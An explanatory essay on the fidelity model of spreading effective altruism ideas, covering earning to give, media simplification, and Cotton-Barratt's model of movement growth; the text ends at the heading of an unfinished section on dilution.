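# The Fidelity Model of Spreading Ideas in Effective Altruism

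## Effective altruism and its early search for an audience

The fidelity model is an argument about how a social movement should spread its ideas. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that began in Oxford, published it in 2017 for people building the effective altruism movement. By then, a small group had spent several years trying to explain an unfamiliar way of thinking to the public. According to the model, the movement's ideas are detailed and depend on one another, and short messages to large audiences lose the detail, so movement builders should prefer slower channels such as books, conferences and long conversations.

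### What effective altruism claims

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find and take the actions that do the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's main website, describes it as both a research field and a practical project, with tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. EA starts from the empirical claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources, so where people give can matter about as much as how much they give.

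Malaria nets are the usual example. Governments in countries like the United States and Britain will typically spend over $1 million to save one life. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, some 180 times less. A donor who trusts these figures, and who thinks a distant child matters as much as a child at home, has a strong reason to buy nets. Both beliefs are necessary, because someone who thinks that charity begins at home can accept the figures and still give locally.

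The estimate is also less simple than it looks. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes $276 million, some of it from another funder, for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, but it thinks the grant adds only 46 million nets to those that would have been distributed anyway. An action's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A donor who ignored this would count twice as many extra nets as the grant provides. Most countries distribute new nets every three years, but nets in Congo seem to last only 18 to 24 months, so GiveWell is supporting distribution every two years in several provinces with high rates of malaria. The slogan "a net saves a life for a few thousand dollars" is roughly right, but it omits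 these details.

Members of the movement apply the same reasoning to whole problems, asking how large each one is, how much progress people could make on it, and how many others already work on it. *Effective altruism in depth* points out that about 1,400 times as many animals pass through American factory farms as through pet shelters, while the shelters receive around $5 billion a year and advocacy against factory farming receives $97 million. To decide where to give, a donor would still need to know whether the advocacy works and how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a dog's. But the comparison shows why people who reason this way often support causes that their neighbours find odd.

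The last idea is a willingness to change one's mind, which the movement calls a "scout mindset". The causes that members favour at any moment are provisional, and *Effective altruism in depth* states that the focus could easily change. The ideas also depend on each other. Without counterfactual thinking, a person who compares causes may give money to a problem that others would have funded anyway. And if a person learns today's list of good charities without the habit of revising it, their knowledge will go out of date.

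The list did change, mostly because of AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The leading AI companies aim to build systems that equal or surpass people at every task. People who worry about AI risk think humans could lose control of such systems, or a tiny elite could use them to gain extreme power. They also consider the problem neglected, because only a few thousand researchers work on making AI systems promote human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making them more powerful.

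*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, traced how priorities shifted within the movement. Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the first survey, in 2015. By 2024 AI risk had drawn level with it, and 35 per cent of respondents called AI risk a top priority against 30 per cent for global health and poverty. Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged rated AI risk higher and global poverty lower than less engaged respondents did. The survey doesn't show whether deeper involvement changes people's priorities or whether people already worried about AI get more involved. Either way, an outsider would probably hear a different order of priorities from someone at the edge of the movement than from someone at its centre.

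### Three organisations and one name

Giving What We Can is the oldest of the three organisations relevant here. In 2009 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, decided to give a large share of his income to effective charities, and found that friends and colleagues were interested in doing something similar. With William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, he set up a society whose members pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income, over their whole careers, to the organisations that can do the most good with it. The pledge covered only the fight against poverty in developing countries until late 2014, when it opened to all causes.

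The society began with 23 members. According to Giving What We Can, its launch in November 2009 attracted significant media attention, and 64 people had joined within a year. Membership passed 1,000 in the summer of 2015 and reached 1,460 by the start of 2016.

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to help people choose careers that do a lot of good, and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life. One of its early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. MacAskill recalled in 2016 that the founders had expected this idea to make 80,000 Hours much more controversial than Giving What We Can, and had kept the two organizations separate partly for that reason. They had also thought that career advice and donating would attract very different people.

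That same year, CEA began as little more than a legal shell. The two groups needed an umbrella organisation so that they could register as a charity and pay staff, and the founders didn't intend the public to hear much about it. They chose its name by vote, and "effective altruism" then caught on as the name of the whole movement.

By the end of 2015, CEA consisted of five largely autonomous teams: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, a policy and research group called the Global Priorities Project, an outreach team, and a central team that handled shared operations. MacAskill called this a "federal" model, and one argument for it was that each team could speak to its own audience in its own tone.

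Once "effective altruism" was in wide use, MacAskill wrote, people came to associate the different messages closely and to refer to CEA as a single organisation. This, along with duplicated projects and slow decisions, was among the reasons four of the five teams merged under one management in 2016. 80,000 Hours stayed autonomous, with CEA as its fiscal sponsor. (Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history* dates Giving What We Can's later separation from CEA to 2020.) The shared name made publicity riskier, because a newspaper story about idealists going to work in banks could now shape what people thought of a charity that asked only for a tenth of their salary.

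### Whom to reach, and how

In 2015, when CEA was helping to promote MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, the effective altruism movement was still tiny. *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) puts its size at "probably the low thousands" and treats how to grow as one of the most important questions a social movement faces. It begins with a trade-off: someone who has discovered a great way to help the world can work on it directly or spend the time persuading others to join in, and direct work by itself usually persuades few people.

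Persuasion has drawbacks beyond the time it takes. In *Movement Development I*, given at CEA's conference series, EA Global, Wiblin (2015) made the strongest case he could against growth. Part of that case was the work of bringing newcomers up to speed. In a movement of a few thousand people, that work falls on people who would otherwise be doing research or running charities.

But the returns to publicity could be very large. The University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher’s ‘10% of future income’ charity pledge* (2015) gives Giving What We Can's estimate that its first 1,000 members would donate over £270 million in their lifetimes, or about £270,000 each. One of those members, an Amazon manager called Lee Bishop, had heard of the pledge through a BBC article. If a news story brings in even one person like that, the donations are worth many times more than the hours spent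 on the interview.

There are reasons to discount this. Lifetime estimates assume that people keep their pledge for decades. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation can directly see donations from only about 30 per cent of its pledgers, and that there is some weak evidence that many of the rest are not meeting the pledge. A press office also chooses which success stories to tell. Bishop's case doesn't show how other readers responded to the same article, and some may have come away misunderstanding the pledge or disliking it.

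*Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) drew on the experience of promoting effective altruism in the West to urge caution about promoting it in China. Articles and websites stay online for years and first impressions are hard to change, so a group that gets its message wrong can damage its later efforts. Todd called this "lock in" and concluded that it was worth delaying broad outreach to improve the chance of getting the message right the first time. The danger seemed especially high in China because of government censorship, but Todd thought the point applied in any language.

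Others in the movement saw much less to fear. The post *A brief argument for rapid movement growth* describes the worst outcome of fast growth as very unlikely and no worse than the status quo. On this view, nothing is lost if someone skims an article, misunderstands it and forgets it, because that person was not going to help anyway. Todd's position requires that something has been lost. Someone who already thinks of effective altruism as "rich bankers' charity" may be less willing to listen to a good introduction later than someone who has never heard of it. Most of the disagreement over mass outreach comes down to how many people form such an impression and how long it lasts.

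Sotala (2017), in *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"*, defended broad outreach on other grounds. Sotala distinguished "high-level" effective altruism from a "low-level" version, in which people use the movement's concepts to do better within a cause they have already chosen. Sotala argued that the low-level version was worth spreading widely, even among people committed to causes the movement considers ineffective, because it would shift the wider culture in the long run. If that is correct, a simplified message can succeed without leading anyone to the full set of ideas.

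How far a movement can simplify its ideas also depends on what it wants its audience to do. When Giving What We Can was an independent organisation, it judged itself mainly by the money donated and pledged. A donor can act well on the single idea that some charities achieve far more than others, which a newspaper can explain in a paragraph. By its 2016 fundraising round, the Centre for Effective Altruism had stopped summing up its work as a ratio of dollars raised to dollars spent. Besides fundraising, it listed aims such as producing research and reducing the risk that the community would collapse or fragment. People who do that research, or choose a career based on these ideas, need to understand most of them together, including the awkward parts about counterfactual impact and changing one's mind. An article that recruits donors well might therefore be a poor way to recruit researchers.

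AI risk made the problem harder because it was difficult to explain briefly and easy to leave out. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous contributors on EA movement growth* argued that if nearly all the movement's leaders were working on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive soon, most public outreach would end up "quite deceptive", because it would probably not mention that belief. The same contributor thought effective altruism should be trying to become a mass movement if transformative AI was further off. Uncertainty about when it would arrive left people ambivalent.

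That omission matters more now. According to 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work), the organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and planned to put its proactive effort there in 2025.

Any message short enough for a newspaper will leave out something the movement's members consider important. But without that message, most readers would probably hear nothing about effective altruism. When does a simplified message do more harm than no message?

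## What the fidelity model says

In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, which CEA published on 4 May 2017, Kerry Vaughan sorted the ways of spreading effective altruism by how much of its nuance they are likely to keep, and argued that movement builders should prefer the ones that keep more. "Fidelity" here means accuracy or adherence to detail. For example, a camera that records a red shirt as blue has low fidelity.

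### The telephone game and the missing context

Vaughan started with the telephone game, in which children whisper a message down a line. Each player has to understand, remember and repeat the message, and each inherits the previous player's mistakes. If the players wrote notes instead, the message would survive better, though bad handwriting would still cause some errors. If they forwarded an email, the last person would get an exact copy. So channels (Vaughan calls them "mechanisms") lie on a continuum, from those that preserve almost none of a message to those that preserve almost all of it.

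Vaughan argued that effective altruism has a somewhat different problem. Its audience usually hears the intended words, but the name covers many nuanced and interrelated ideas, and some channels have no room for them. Communicators therefore strip out the depth, the nuance or both, and people come away with something similar to effective altruism but not the same. Some think it means earning as much money as you can and giving it to the charities GiveWell recommends. Others think its members care only about programmes tested in randomised controlled trials, which assign people to a treatment by chance. Both versions are partly true, and wrong mainly because of what they leave out. Vaughan thought cleverer framing would help somewhat but probably wouldn't be enough.

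This difference affects which channels look good. In the telephone game, errors build up with every extra player, and writing the message down prevents this. When the context is missing, most of the damage happens before anyone repeats the idea, and a forwarded email passes it on unchanged. The telephone game is a chain of one-to-one conversations, but it works badly because the players whisper and get only one try. When two people have an afternoon to talk and can ask questions, conversation is one of the best channels on Vaughan's list.

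### Four questions about a channel

Vaughan proposed judging a channel by four components. Breadth is how many ideas it lets people explore, and depth is how much nuance they can add to each. Environment is whether the audience is in a setting that helps them change their opinions. Feedback is whether the communicator can adapt the message over time to make it more accurate.

At one extreme, a heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four components. Twitter capped posts at 140 characters at the time, which left no room for breadth or depth, and Vaughan considered politics a very bad environment for changing anyone's mind and expected little useful feedback. At the other extreme, a long personal conversation does well because two people can cover many ideas in detail, face to face, and can stop when one of them misunderstands something. Vaughan rated a multi-day conference with experts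 about as highly.

The channels in between are harder to place. The table's scores for a newspaper profile, a podcast and a book are illustrative rather than measured.

| Channel | Breadth | Depth | Environment | Feedback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated Twitter argument | Low | Low | Poor | Low | Vaughan |
| Long conversation | High | High | Good | High | Vaughan |
| Newspaper profile | Medium | Low | Mixed | Low | Illustration |
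| Podcast interview | High | High | Fairly good | Medium | Illustration |
| Book | High | High | Fairly good | Slow | Illustration |

A newspaper profile can have surprising breadth. Dylan Matthews's 2013 profile of a young trader in The Washington Post covers the philosopher Peter Singer, malaria nets, cash transfers, GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Each gets only a few paragraphs, though, so depth is low. Readers are alone and have no position to defend in public, but they probably didn't open the paper intending to rethink their careers. The writer also has little chance to correct any misunderstandings.

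A podcast host with an hour or two can ask what a confused listener would want to ask but can't, and can return to a misunderstanding in a later episode. A book has the most room, but its author, who may learn from reviews that readers have missed the point, can correct this only in a new edition.

Vaughan gave no weights for the components. A book probably does better than a conversation on breadth and worse on feedback, but the model gives no way to decide which matters more. Audience size isn't a component either, so a channel that reaches only one person can still score perfectly. All four components describe what a channel allows, which may differ from how people use it. For example, someone who has misunderstood earning to give can use a long conversation to pass on the misunderstanding in detail.

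The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* later condensed the post into a few sentences. It describes a method as likely to have higher fidelity if it allows more ideas, or more nuanced ones, in "an environment where feedback is possible". This merges two of the model's components and omits the part about helping people change their opinions. The summary also advises readers to think about how to retain nuance on any platform, presumably including mass media.

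### Earning to give, in full and in headlines

Vaughan's main example was earning to give. Vaughan called the core idea "nuanced and sophisticated" and listed some of what it involves: replaceability, comparative advantage, career capital and the fungibility of resources. Vaughan's examples of channels that could convey all this were a 15-page philosophy paper by MacAskill, a 100-page master's thesis by Todd and the 80,000 Hours blog.

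MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate called Sophie with two job offers. She could work for a charity as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or she could earn $150,000 elsewhere, donate two-thirds of it and live on the same $50,000. MacAskill gave four reasons to think she would do more good by donating:

- Her donations could pay for a charity worker in her place and for another one as well.
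- Money is fungible, meaning that she can spend it on almost any cause. The best health programmes in poor countries produce about 60 times as much benefit for the same resources as the median one, and a donor can pick the best, while an employee has to work wherever there is a vacancy.
- Her view of which cause matters most will probably change over 30 years, and it is easier to redirect donations than a career.
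- She is replaceable as a charity worker. If she would save ten lives a week and the next candidate would save nine, then by taking the job she saves one. But if she decides not to become a donor, it's very unlikely that anyone will donate in her place.

These advantages multiply. MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate could fund two workers, at a charity ten times more cost-effective than the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened without her. She would therefore make 40 times the difference by donating (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). MacAskill concluded that donating from a morally innocuous job is "typically" better than charity work. He also argued that it is often better still to take a morally controversial job, such as one in petrochemicals or some kinds of finance, if it pays more. Part of the reason is that someone else would otherwise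 do the job and cause much the same harm.

Replaceability is less simple than the example of Sophie suggests. Todd had already criticised the simple comparison between a person and their replacement in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), because the replacement gives up some other job, which somebody else then fills, and so on down a chain. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd added that employers sometimes can't find anyone else suitable, and that their first choice may be much better than their second. Even if a surgeon's true impact is half of what it seems, half of a large benefit is still large, and so is half of a large harm. Todd thought people had been wrongly using replaceability to excuse harmful jobs and to turn down good ones at charities, and apologised for the "misleadingly simple view" that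 80,000 Hours had sometimes presented in its early days.

MacAskill's four arguments don't include comparative advantage or career capital, the other two items on Vaughan's list. In 2015, 80,000 Hours named both as stronger reasons for earning to give than replaceability. Some people are unusually good at making money compared with whatever else they could do, so it makes sense for them to specialise in that and leave the direct work to others. Career capital means the skills, contacts and credentials that help someone later on, and high-paying jobs often provide a lot of it. A graduate might spend a few years in consulting while donating, then move into policy.

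So a peer-reviewed paper, one of Vaughan's examples of a high-fidelity channel, also left out about half of the full idea. It made up for this with depth, by defining terms carefully and replying to objections.

The headlines had neither breadth nor depth. Vaughan quoted three, of which the best known is "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", from The Washington Post of 31 May 2013. Matthews's article was about Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old MIT graduate who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm and gave away about half of what he earned. The headline omits the donations, which are the purpose of earning to give. It also reads as advice to everyone, although Matthews wrote that MacAskill, Ord and their organisations didn't think earning to give was the best choice "for all or even most people". Matthews mentioned policy, advocacy and research as alternatives. He also illustrated comparative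 advantage, without using the term, by quoting MacAskill's reason for staying out of finance, which was that he could influence people instead. The article doesn't discuss career capital, and it touches on replaceability only in a remark by Singer about how little difference one more philosophy professor makes.

The headline of Gunther (2015), *Forget your dreams. Earn to give*, does mention giving. The text describes earning to give as something for "some people – not all or most, by any means". Its main example is Ben West, a software engineer who started a company, lived on about $15,000 a year and had committed nearly all of his equity to charity. The headline omits the "some people" qualification and tells readers to forget their dreams, whereas 80,000 Hours treats enjoying a high-earning job as a reason to choose this path. The text also omits replaceability and career capital. The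 third headline is about young professionals who believe that joining Wall Street and making millions is their best chance of saving the world. It reports a belief instead of giving an order but, like the first, leaves out the donations.

The two articles included the most important qualification, and only the headlines left it out. This complicates the model a little, because it rates a newspaper article as one channel, while many people read only the headline and a few read to the end.

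Journalists simplified the idea, but Vaughan acknowledged that MacAskill and other early promoters had also given them a simplistic version. MacAskill's article for Quartz, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity*, is a good example. It explains replaceability well, by asking whether you should push aside someone giving CPR to a heart-attack victim so that you can do it yourself. It also covers the gap in pay and the differences between charities. But it leaves out comparative advantage and career capital, and MacAskill never warns that most people should do something else.

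This may be partly because MacAskill didn't yet think so. In July 2015 he asked the 80,000 Hours team what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term. The four answers, which 80,000 Hours (2015) published only as a straw poll, were 10, 15, 15 and 20 per cent. MacAskill explained that the organisation used to favour a larger share, had led with earning to give as a marketing strategy, and hadn't pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He regretted not having understood "the way in which ideas spread and stick".

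This matters for the model because fidelity requires an original to compare with. The journal accepted MacAskill's paper ten days before "Join Wall Street. Save the world." appeared. In the paper, MacAskill called donating "typically" better than charity work and was prepared to defend some controversial jobs, so the headline is a crude but roughly right version of his view. It misleads most readers about the views of 2015. In *Earning to give*, its more recent account, 80,000 Hours limits the idea to jobs that people believe are morally neutral or positive, and doesn't consider it typically the best way to make an impact. The gap between 80,000 Hours and its public image came partly from the press and partly from 80,000 Hours changing its mind.

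Still, the simple version spread widely. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that staff at an Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco in August 2014 found that many attendees, "supposedly the people who know us best", saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. Corrections had side effects. 80,000 Hours later judged that a post meant to play down earning to give had made a much stronger impression than intended. It had also begun to talk about "talent gaps", partly to show that the movement needed people as well as money. According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, that phrase then caused widespread confusion, and 80,000 Hours had to explain that a talented person without the specific skills in demand might still struggle to find a job in the movement.

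### The argument in five premises

Vaughan didn't number the steps of the argument, but it needs at least these five:

1. The ideas of effective altruism are nuanced and depend on one another.
2. Channels differ in fidelity.
3. Low-fidelity channels produce altered versions of the ideas.
4. Altered versions are costly.
5. Avoiding low-fidelity channels reduces that cost.

Therefore, movement builders should prefer high-fidelity channels.

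Earning to give is good evidence for premise 1. When people explain it without comparative advantage, advice for a minority of graduates becomes an instruction to all of them, and when they add a careless version of replaceability, it can become an excuse for doing harm. Premise 2 is hard to deny at the extremes, although how a podcast ranks against a book is debatable.

The evidence for premise 3 is weaker than Vaughan's examples suggest. Three headlines are a small sample, and Vaughan picked them because they illustrate the problem. The experience of 80,000 Hours is better evidence, since its staff saw the same thing happen with several ideas. By the end of 2017 they had added career capital to the list, and 80,000 Hours said misunderstanding was to some extent unavoidable when spreading complex ideas "in a mass format". But readers had picked up the mistaken view of career capital from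 the organisation's own career guide, which is much longer than a newspaper article. This suggests that an idea can lose its qualifications even when there is plenty of room to include them.

Vaughan based premise 4 on two other models. One concerns people who hear of the movement without coming to like it, and the other concerns ideas that weaken over time. Vaughan was unsure whether this weakening was a serious problem. Premise 5 assumes that when the movement avoids a channel, fewer altered versions of its ideas circulate there. That isn't guaranteed, because a reporter can write, without any help from CEA, about traders who give away their salaries.

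Even if all five premises are true, they establish only that low-fidelity channels have a drawback. To conclude that a movement should avoid them, one must also believe that the drawback outweighs the value of the extra audience. Vaughan recognised this and accepted that simplification is fine in some cases. The press articles, for example, probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than MacAskill's paper did. The post begins "a general case for being cautious", which needs further models and assumptions to complete. This is a weaker claim than the one people sometimes remember, that effective altruists shouldn't talk to newspapers.

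### Three meanings of fidelity

The post uses "fidelity" for at least three things: exact copying, completeness, and the audience's readiness to change its opinions in response to reasons. The telephone game is about copying, and breadth and depth are about completeness. The audience's readiness belongs to the environment component. It fits the dictionary definition of fidelity least well, because a message can be accurate whatever mood its audience is in.

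Vaughan's worry about effective altruism is clearly that its ideas will spread incompletely, so the telephone game, which is about copying errors, is a slightly misleading way to introduce it. Suppose that people forward the slogan "Join Wall Street. Save the world." by email, word for word, to a million others. Every copy is equally incomplete, and better copying makes things worse because it spreads the incomplete version further. Whether any of the million are ready to update depends on where they read it and who sent it. If a friend instead explains earning to give over dinner, without using any of MacAskill's sentences, the listener may well end up with the whole idea.

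Some readers understand the argument fully and still reject it, and they are a harder case. *Earning to give vs altruistic career choice revisited* replies point by point to MacAskill's Quartz article, which said that salaries in finance can exceed $500,000 for people who do well. The reply points out that only about 1 per cent of Americans earn that much, and that anyone able to do so has skills that might achieve more than two or three average charity workers could. An essay on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objects that some finance jobs do more harm than any donation could repair. It cites a Wall Street veteran's view that everyone in the mortgage securitisation business would have to give away more than they ever made to undo the damage. It also acknowledges that MacAskill had considered such harms in the journal paper.

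These critics received the ideas in full detail and weren't persuaded. The communication succeeded if fidelity means completeness, but it failed if fidelity requires people to accept the idea, in which case "fidelity" is just another word for persuasion. The environment component can be read more charitably as a claim about how much of the message people take in. People in the middle of a Twitter fight skip the qualifications because they are looking for something to attack, while people at ease are more likely to absorb them. On this reading, communication still succeeds when someone listens calmly and rejects the idea.

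Vaughan doesn't choose between these readings. Vaughan separately assumes that many people would respond favourably to effective altruism if they understood it. That may be true, but a more complete message won't always be more attractive. A writer for Washington Monthly admired Trigg's dedication but disliked what seemed to be the article's "implicit condemnation of virtually the entire human race". Knowing that 80,000 Hours recommended earning to give to only a minority might have made the writer less critical, though a careful explanation of Singer's view that people are obliged to give far more than they do might have had the opposite effect.

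To measure a channel's fidelity, a researcher would therefore have to ask its audience what 80,000 Hours recommends, to whom and why. Asking whether they approve would measure something else, because a person could answer those questions correctly after a long conversation and still think the advice was bad.

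## Why altered ideas were thought costly

Vaughan had two reasons for thinking that altered versions of effective altruism do harm. One came from Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model, in which growing faster now can leave a movement smaller later. The other was dilution, the gradual weakening of a movement's ideas until they differ little from common opinion. Both are easier to believe if, as Todd argued in 2018, first impressions are hard to reverse.

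### Awareness and inclination

Cotton-Barratt described each person by their awareness, meaning how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, meaning how favourably they regard it or would regard it if they knew more. On a chart with awareness on the horizontal axis and inclination on the vertical axis, nearly everyone starts on the left, because few people have heard of a young movement. They move right as they learn about it, and may also move up or down a little.

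The movement consists of people who know about it and like it. People who know about it and dislike it also matter, because they make newcomers less favourable to it, just as supporters make them more favourable. Opponents can also block changes in policy, so a small group that nobody opposes may achieve more policy change than a larger group with vocal enemies.

Cotton-Barratt compared two kinds of outreach. Publicity makes many people aware of the movement, for example through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people and mainly improves their opinion of it, for example through a persuasive newspaper article. Which is better depends on where the movement is heading, and the model has four long-run outcomes:

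- **Saturation:** the movement grows large enough to do all the useful work, and people drift away, as they do after a fundraising drive for a particular project.
- **Collapse:** opinion turns against the movement, or its supporters lose their enthusiasm and nobody recruits new ones. Cotton-Barratt's example is Marxism.
- **Controversy:** almost everyone knows about the movement, and some support it while many don't, as with abortion.
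- **Acceptance:** almost everyone knows about it and agrees, as with ending the use of lead in consumer products.

Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism would most likely become controversial, and ruled out saturation because the movement was unlikely to run out of useful things to do. One reader replied that growth could also stop because the movement had reached everyone who would ever join.

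The model favours raising awareness if any of these is true:

- The movement has a natural maximum size that nobody can change.
- Almost everyone will join once they know enough.
- Work done early is much more valuable than work done later.
- Inclination is much harder to change than awareness.

It favours improving inclination, and avoiding controversy, if:

- People's opinions of the movement depend heavily on the opinions of those around them.
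- The movement could level off at very different sizes, depending on how people see it.
- The work itself will need political consensus.

### What a new member is worth

When the eventual size is fixed, outreach can only bring growth forward. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of doing so is:

benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

A movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000 would be one day ahead of schedule if it gained ten extra recruits. Each of the 90,000 people still to come would then join a day sooner, adding 90,000 person-days of work, or about 247 person-years. Each extra recruit would therefore add about 25 years of work to what the movement would have done anyway.

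The answer depends heavily on the movement's eventual size. If the movement stops at 20,000, each recruit is worth about 2.7 years, and if it reaches 10 million, about 2,700. (Cotton-Barratt rounded these to 2.5 and 2,500.) The formula also assumes that everything advances together, including the number of people who have vaguely heard of the movement and the number who are nearly persuaded. If someone gets ten people who already consider themselves almost members of Giving What We Can to fill in the form, membership rises by ten, but ten fewer people are left to persuade. Cotton-Barratt would discount that kind of outreach by up to a factor of ten.

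The argument so far favours publicity, but that changes when outreach can affect the movement's eventual size. Suppose the same movement of 10,000, still gaining 10 people a day, is heading for a million. A controversial stunt would bring in 300 people but permanently put off 1 per cent of those who might have joined. The stunt would seem worthwhile at the time, because 1 per cent of the current membership is only 100 people.

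The 300 recruits put the movement 30 days ahead. With 990,000 people still to come, the gain is 29.7 million person-days, or about 81,000 person-years. But losing 1 per cent of a million people leaves the movement 10,000 smaller. Over the twenty years after it levels off, that is a loss of 200,000 person-years, about two and a half times the gain.

That result depends on the numbers chosen. If the stunt put off 0.4 per cent of potential members instead of 1 per cent, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel. The loss also comes late. A movement of 10,000 that gains 10 people a day is growing by about 37 per cent a year, and even if it kept growing at that rate, it would take about 15 years to reach a million. The loss would match the gain only if the stunt were still putting people off several years after that. Few newspaper stories affect people for that long on their own, though a lasting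 reputation might.

Small improvements in opinion can be just as powerful. Cotton-Barratt imagined a population of around a billion whose inclination to join follows a bell curve, with only the most favourable people joining. If the threshold for joining is 3.8 standard deviations above average, the movement levels off at 72,000 people. If it is 3.7, the movement gains another 35,000, almost half as many again. Cotton-Barratt likened a shift of 0.2 standard deviations to about 1.5 centimetres of height, so this shift of 0.1 is equivalent to less than a centimetre.

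The effect is so large because very few people are that far from the average. If a movement appealed to everyone whose inclination towards it was above average, the same shift would raise its share of the population from 50 to 54 per cent, an increase of only 8 per cent. So a small change in reputation makes the largest proportional difference to a movement that appeals to very few people.

### Guesses in dollars

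Cotton-Barratt also tried to estimate the dollar value of both kinds of outreach. The estimate started with 3,000 members, each doing $5,000 of direct work a year, including donations. The annual total might eventually be anywhere from $250 million to $50 billion, with a mean of about $10 billion. One recruit would bring that future forward by a tenth of a day, which Cotton-Barratt cut to a fortieth because people pass through many steps before joining. A fortieth of a day at $10 billion a year is about $700,000. Cotton-Barratt then applied further discounts, partly because later work may be worth less, and valued a recruit at $300,000.

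To estimate the value of inclination, Cotton-Barratt considered people who already knew something substantial about the movement. He first valued a noticeable improvement in one such person's opinion at $1.2 million. He halved this because the benefits would come late, then divided it by four because opinions fade over time and as they pass between people, which left $150,000.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that a recruit is worth twice as much as a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion of the movement. If lowering someone's opinion does as much harm as raising it does good, an article that recruits one person does net harm only if it also makes more than two people who know the movement fairly well think noticeably less of it. That could easily happen, but the figures are not evidence that it usually does.

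Cotton-Barratt admitted that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but would have been mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A reader who commented on the paper would not have been surprised by an error that large. The reader also doubted that the movement could get very large, suspected that inclination might be very hard to change, and disagreed with the paper's emphasis on it. Cotton-Barratt explained that the paper had taken one or two weeks and should complement empirical work. Still, in 2022 Max Dalton, who then led CEA, commented on Cotton-Barratt's post that this line of thinking had influenced a lot of community building, "mostly for better".

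In a foreword dated November 2017, six months after Vaughan's post, Cotton-Barratt acknowledged an important omission from the paper. Communicating and coordinating get harder as a movement grows, so doubling its size may add much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a problem, so the ideal community might include as many as possible of those best placed to help and few others, which for some problems would make it quite small. Cotton-Barratt missed this partly because the paper's main example was global poverty, where more supporters are useful even in a large movement.

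The omission weakens the case against the stunt. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement's value rises with the square root of its size, so it must quadruple in size to double its value. The loss from the stunt would then be only about a third larger than the gain. But the foreword also gives a new reason to be cautious about mass outreach, which does little to select for people who can contribute a lot.

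### Does a simple message make people like the movement less?

Vaughan concluded from this model that making people aware of effective altruism without making them more inclined toward it can win some people now but reduce the number who might ever join. Low-fidelity channels seemed likely to do this, assuming many people would like effective altruism if they understood it. The article "Join Wall Street. Save the world." might have made people aware of the movement without making them like it, whereas a conference might do both.

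The model doesn't quite support that lesson. If publicity leaves inclination unchanged, the movement reaches the same size sooner. The stunt does damage because it puts off 1 per cent of potential members. Vaughan therefore needs the stronger assumption that simplified messages either make people like the movement less or turn people who would have quietly disliked it into active opponents. Cotton-Barratt suggested the second possibility in a footnote, writing that advocacy is probably slower than publicity at creating members but much slower still at creating opponents.

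The model also has no clear place for people who misunderstand effective altruism. Awareness measures how much people know, but someone who thinks effective altruism is a charity for rich bankers has heard of it and is mostly wrong about it. If they dislike the charity they imagine but would like effective altruism as it really is, their inclination is low by the first half of its definition and high by the second.

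Vaughan also linked inclination to the channel, while Cotton-Barratt linked it mainly to the message. Cotton-Barratt's example of advocacy, a persuasive newspaper article, would do badly on Vaughan's components of depth and feedback. Cotton-Barratt thought an introductory article in a popular outlet could improve people's opinions or harm them to gain attention, depending on its style. A friendly column about malaria nets may leave out nearly everything distinctive about effective altruism and still make readers think better of effective altruism.

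The short version may be more attractive than the full set of ideas. Many people who like the idea of buying nets would be less keen on ideas that can lead to working on AI or to leaving a good charity job to someone else. When researchers tested public reactions to the movement's vocabulary, people liked the terms "effective giving" and "high impact giving", but liked them less when they came with a description. Cotton-Barratt thought that suggesting a moral obligation to give was most likely to provoke hostility, and saw this as a reason to present giving as an opportunity. That would probably improve inclination, but it would also play down the obligation, which Singer and others in the movement believe in.

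Polling gives some idea of the damage done by 2023. By then the press had covered both earning to give and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was earning to give and later faced fraud charges. According to a forum post that The Nonlinear Library republished as audio, only about 3 per cent of respondents seemed to have really heard of effective altruism, or about 1 per cent on a stricter test. The polling company YouGov found attitudes to be 81 per cent positive. This is evidence against the idea that bad publicity had turned most informed people against the movement. But these figures wouldn't capture people who remember a story about bankers and have forgotten the movement's name, or people who might have joined if they had heard about it differently.

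### Dilution

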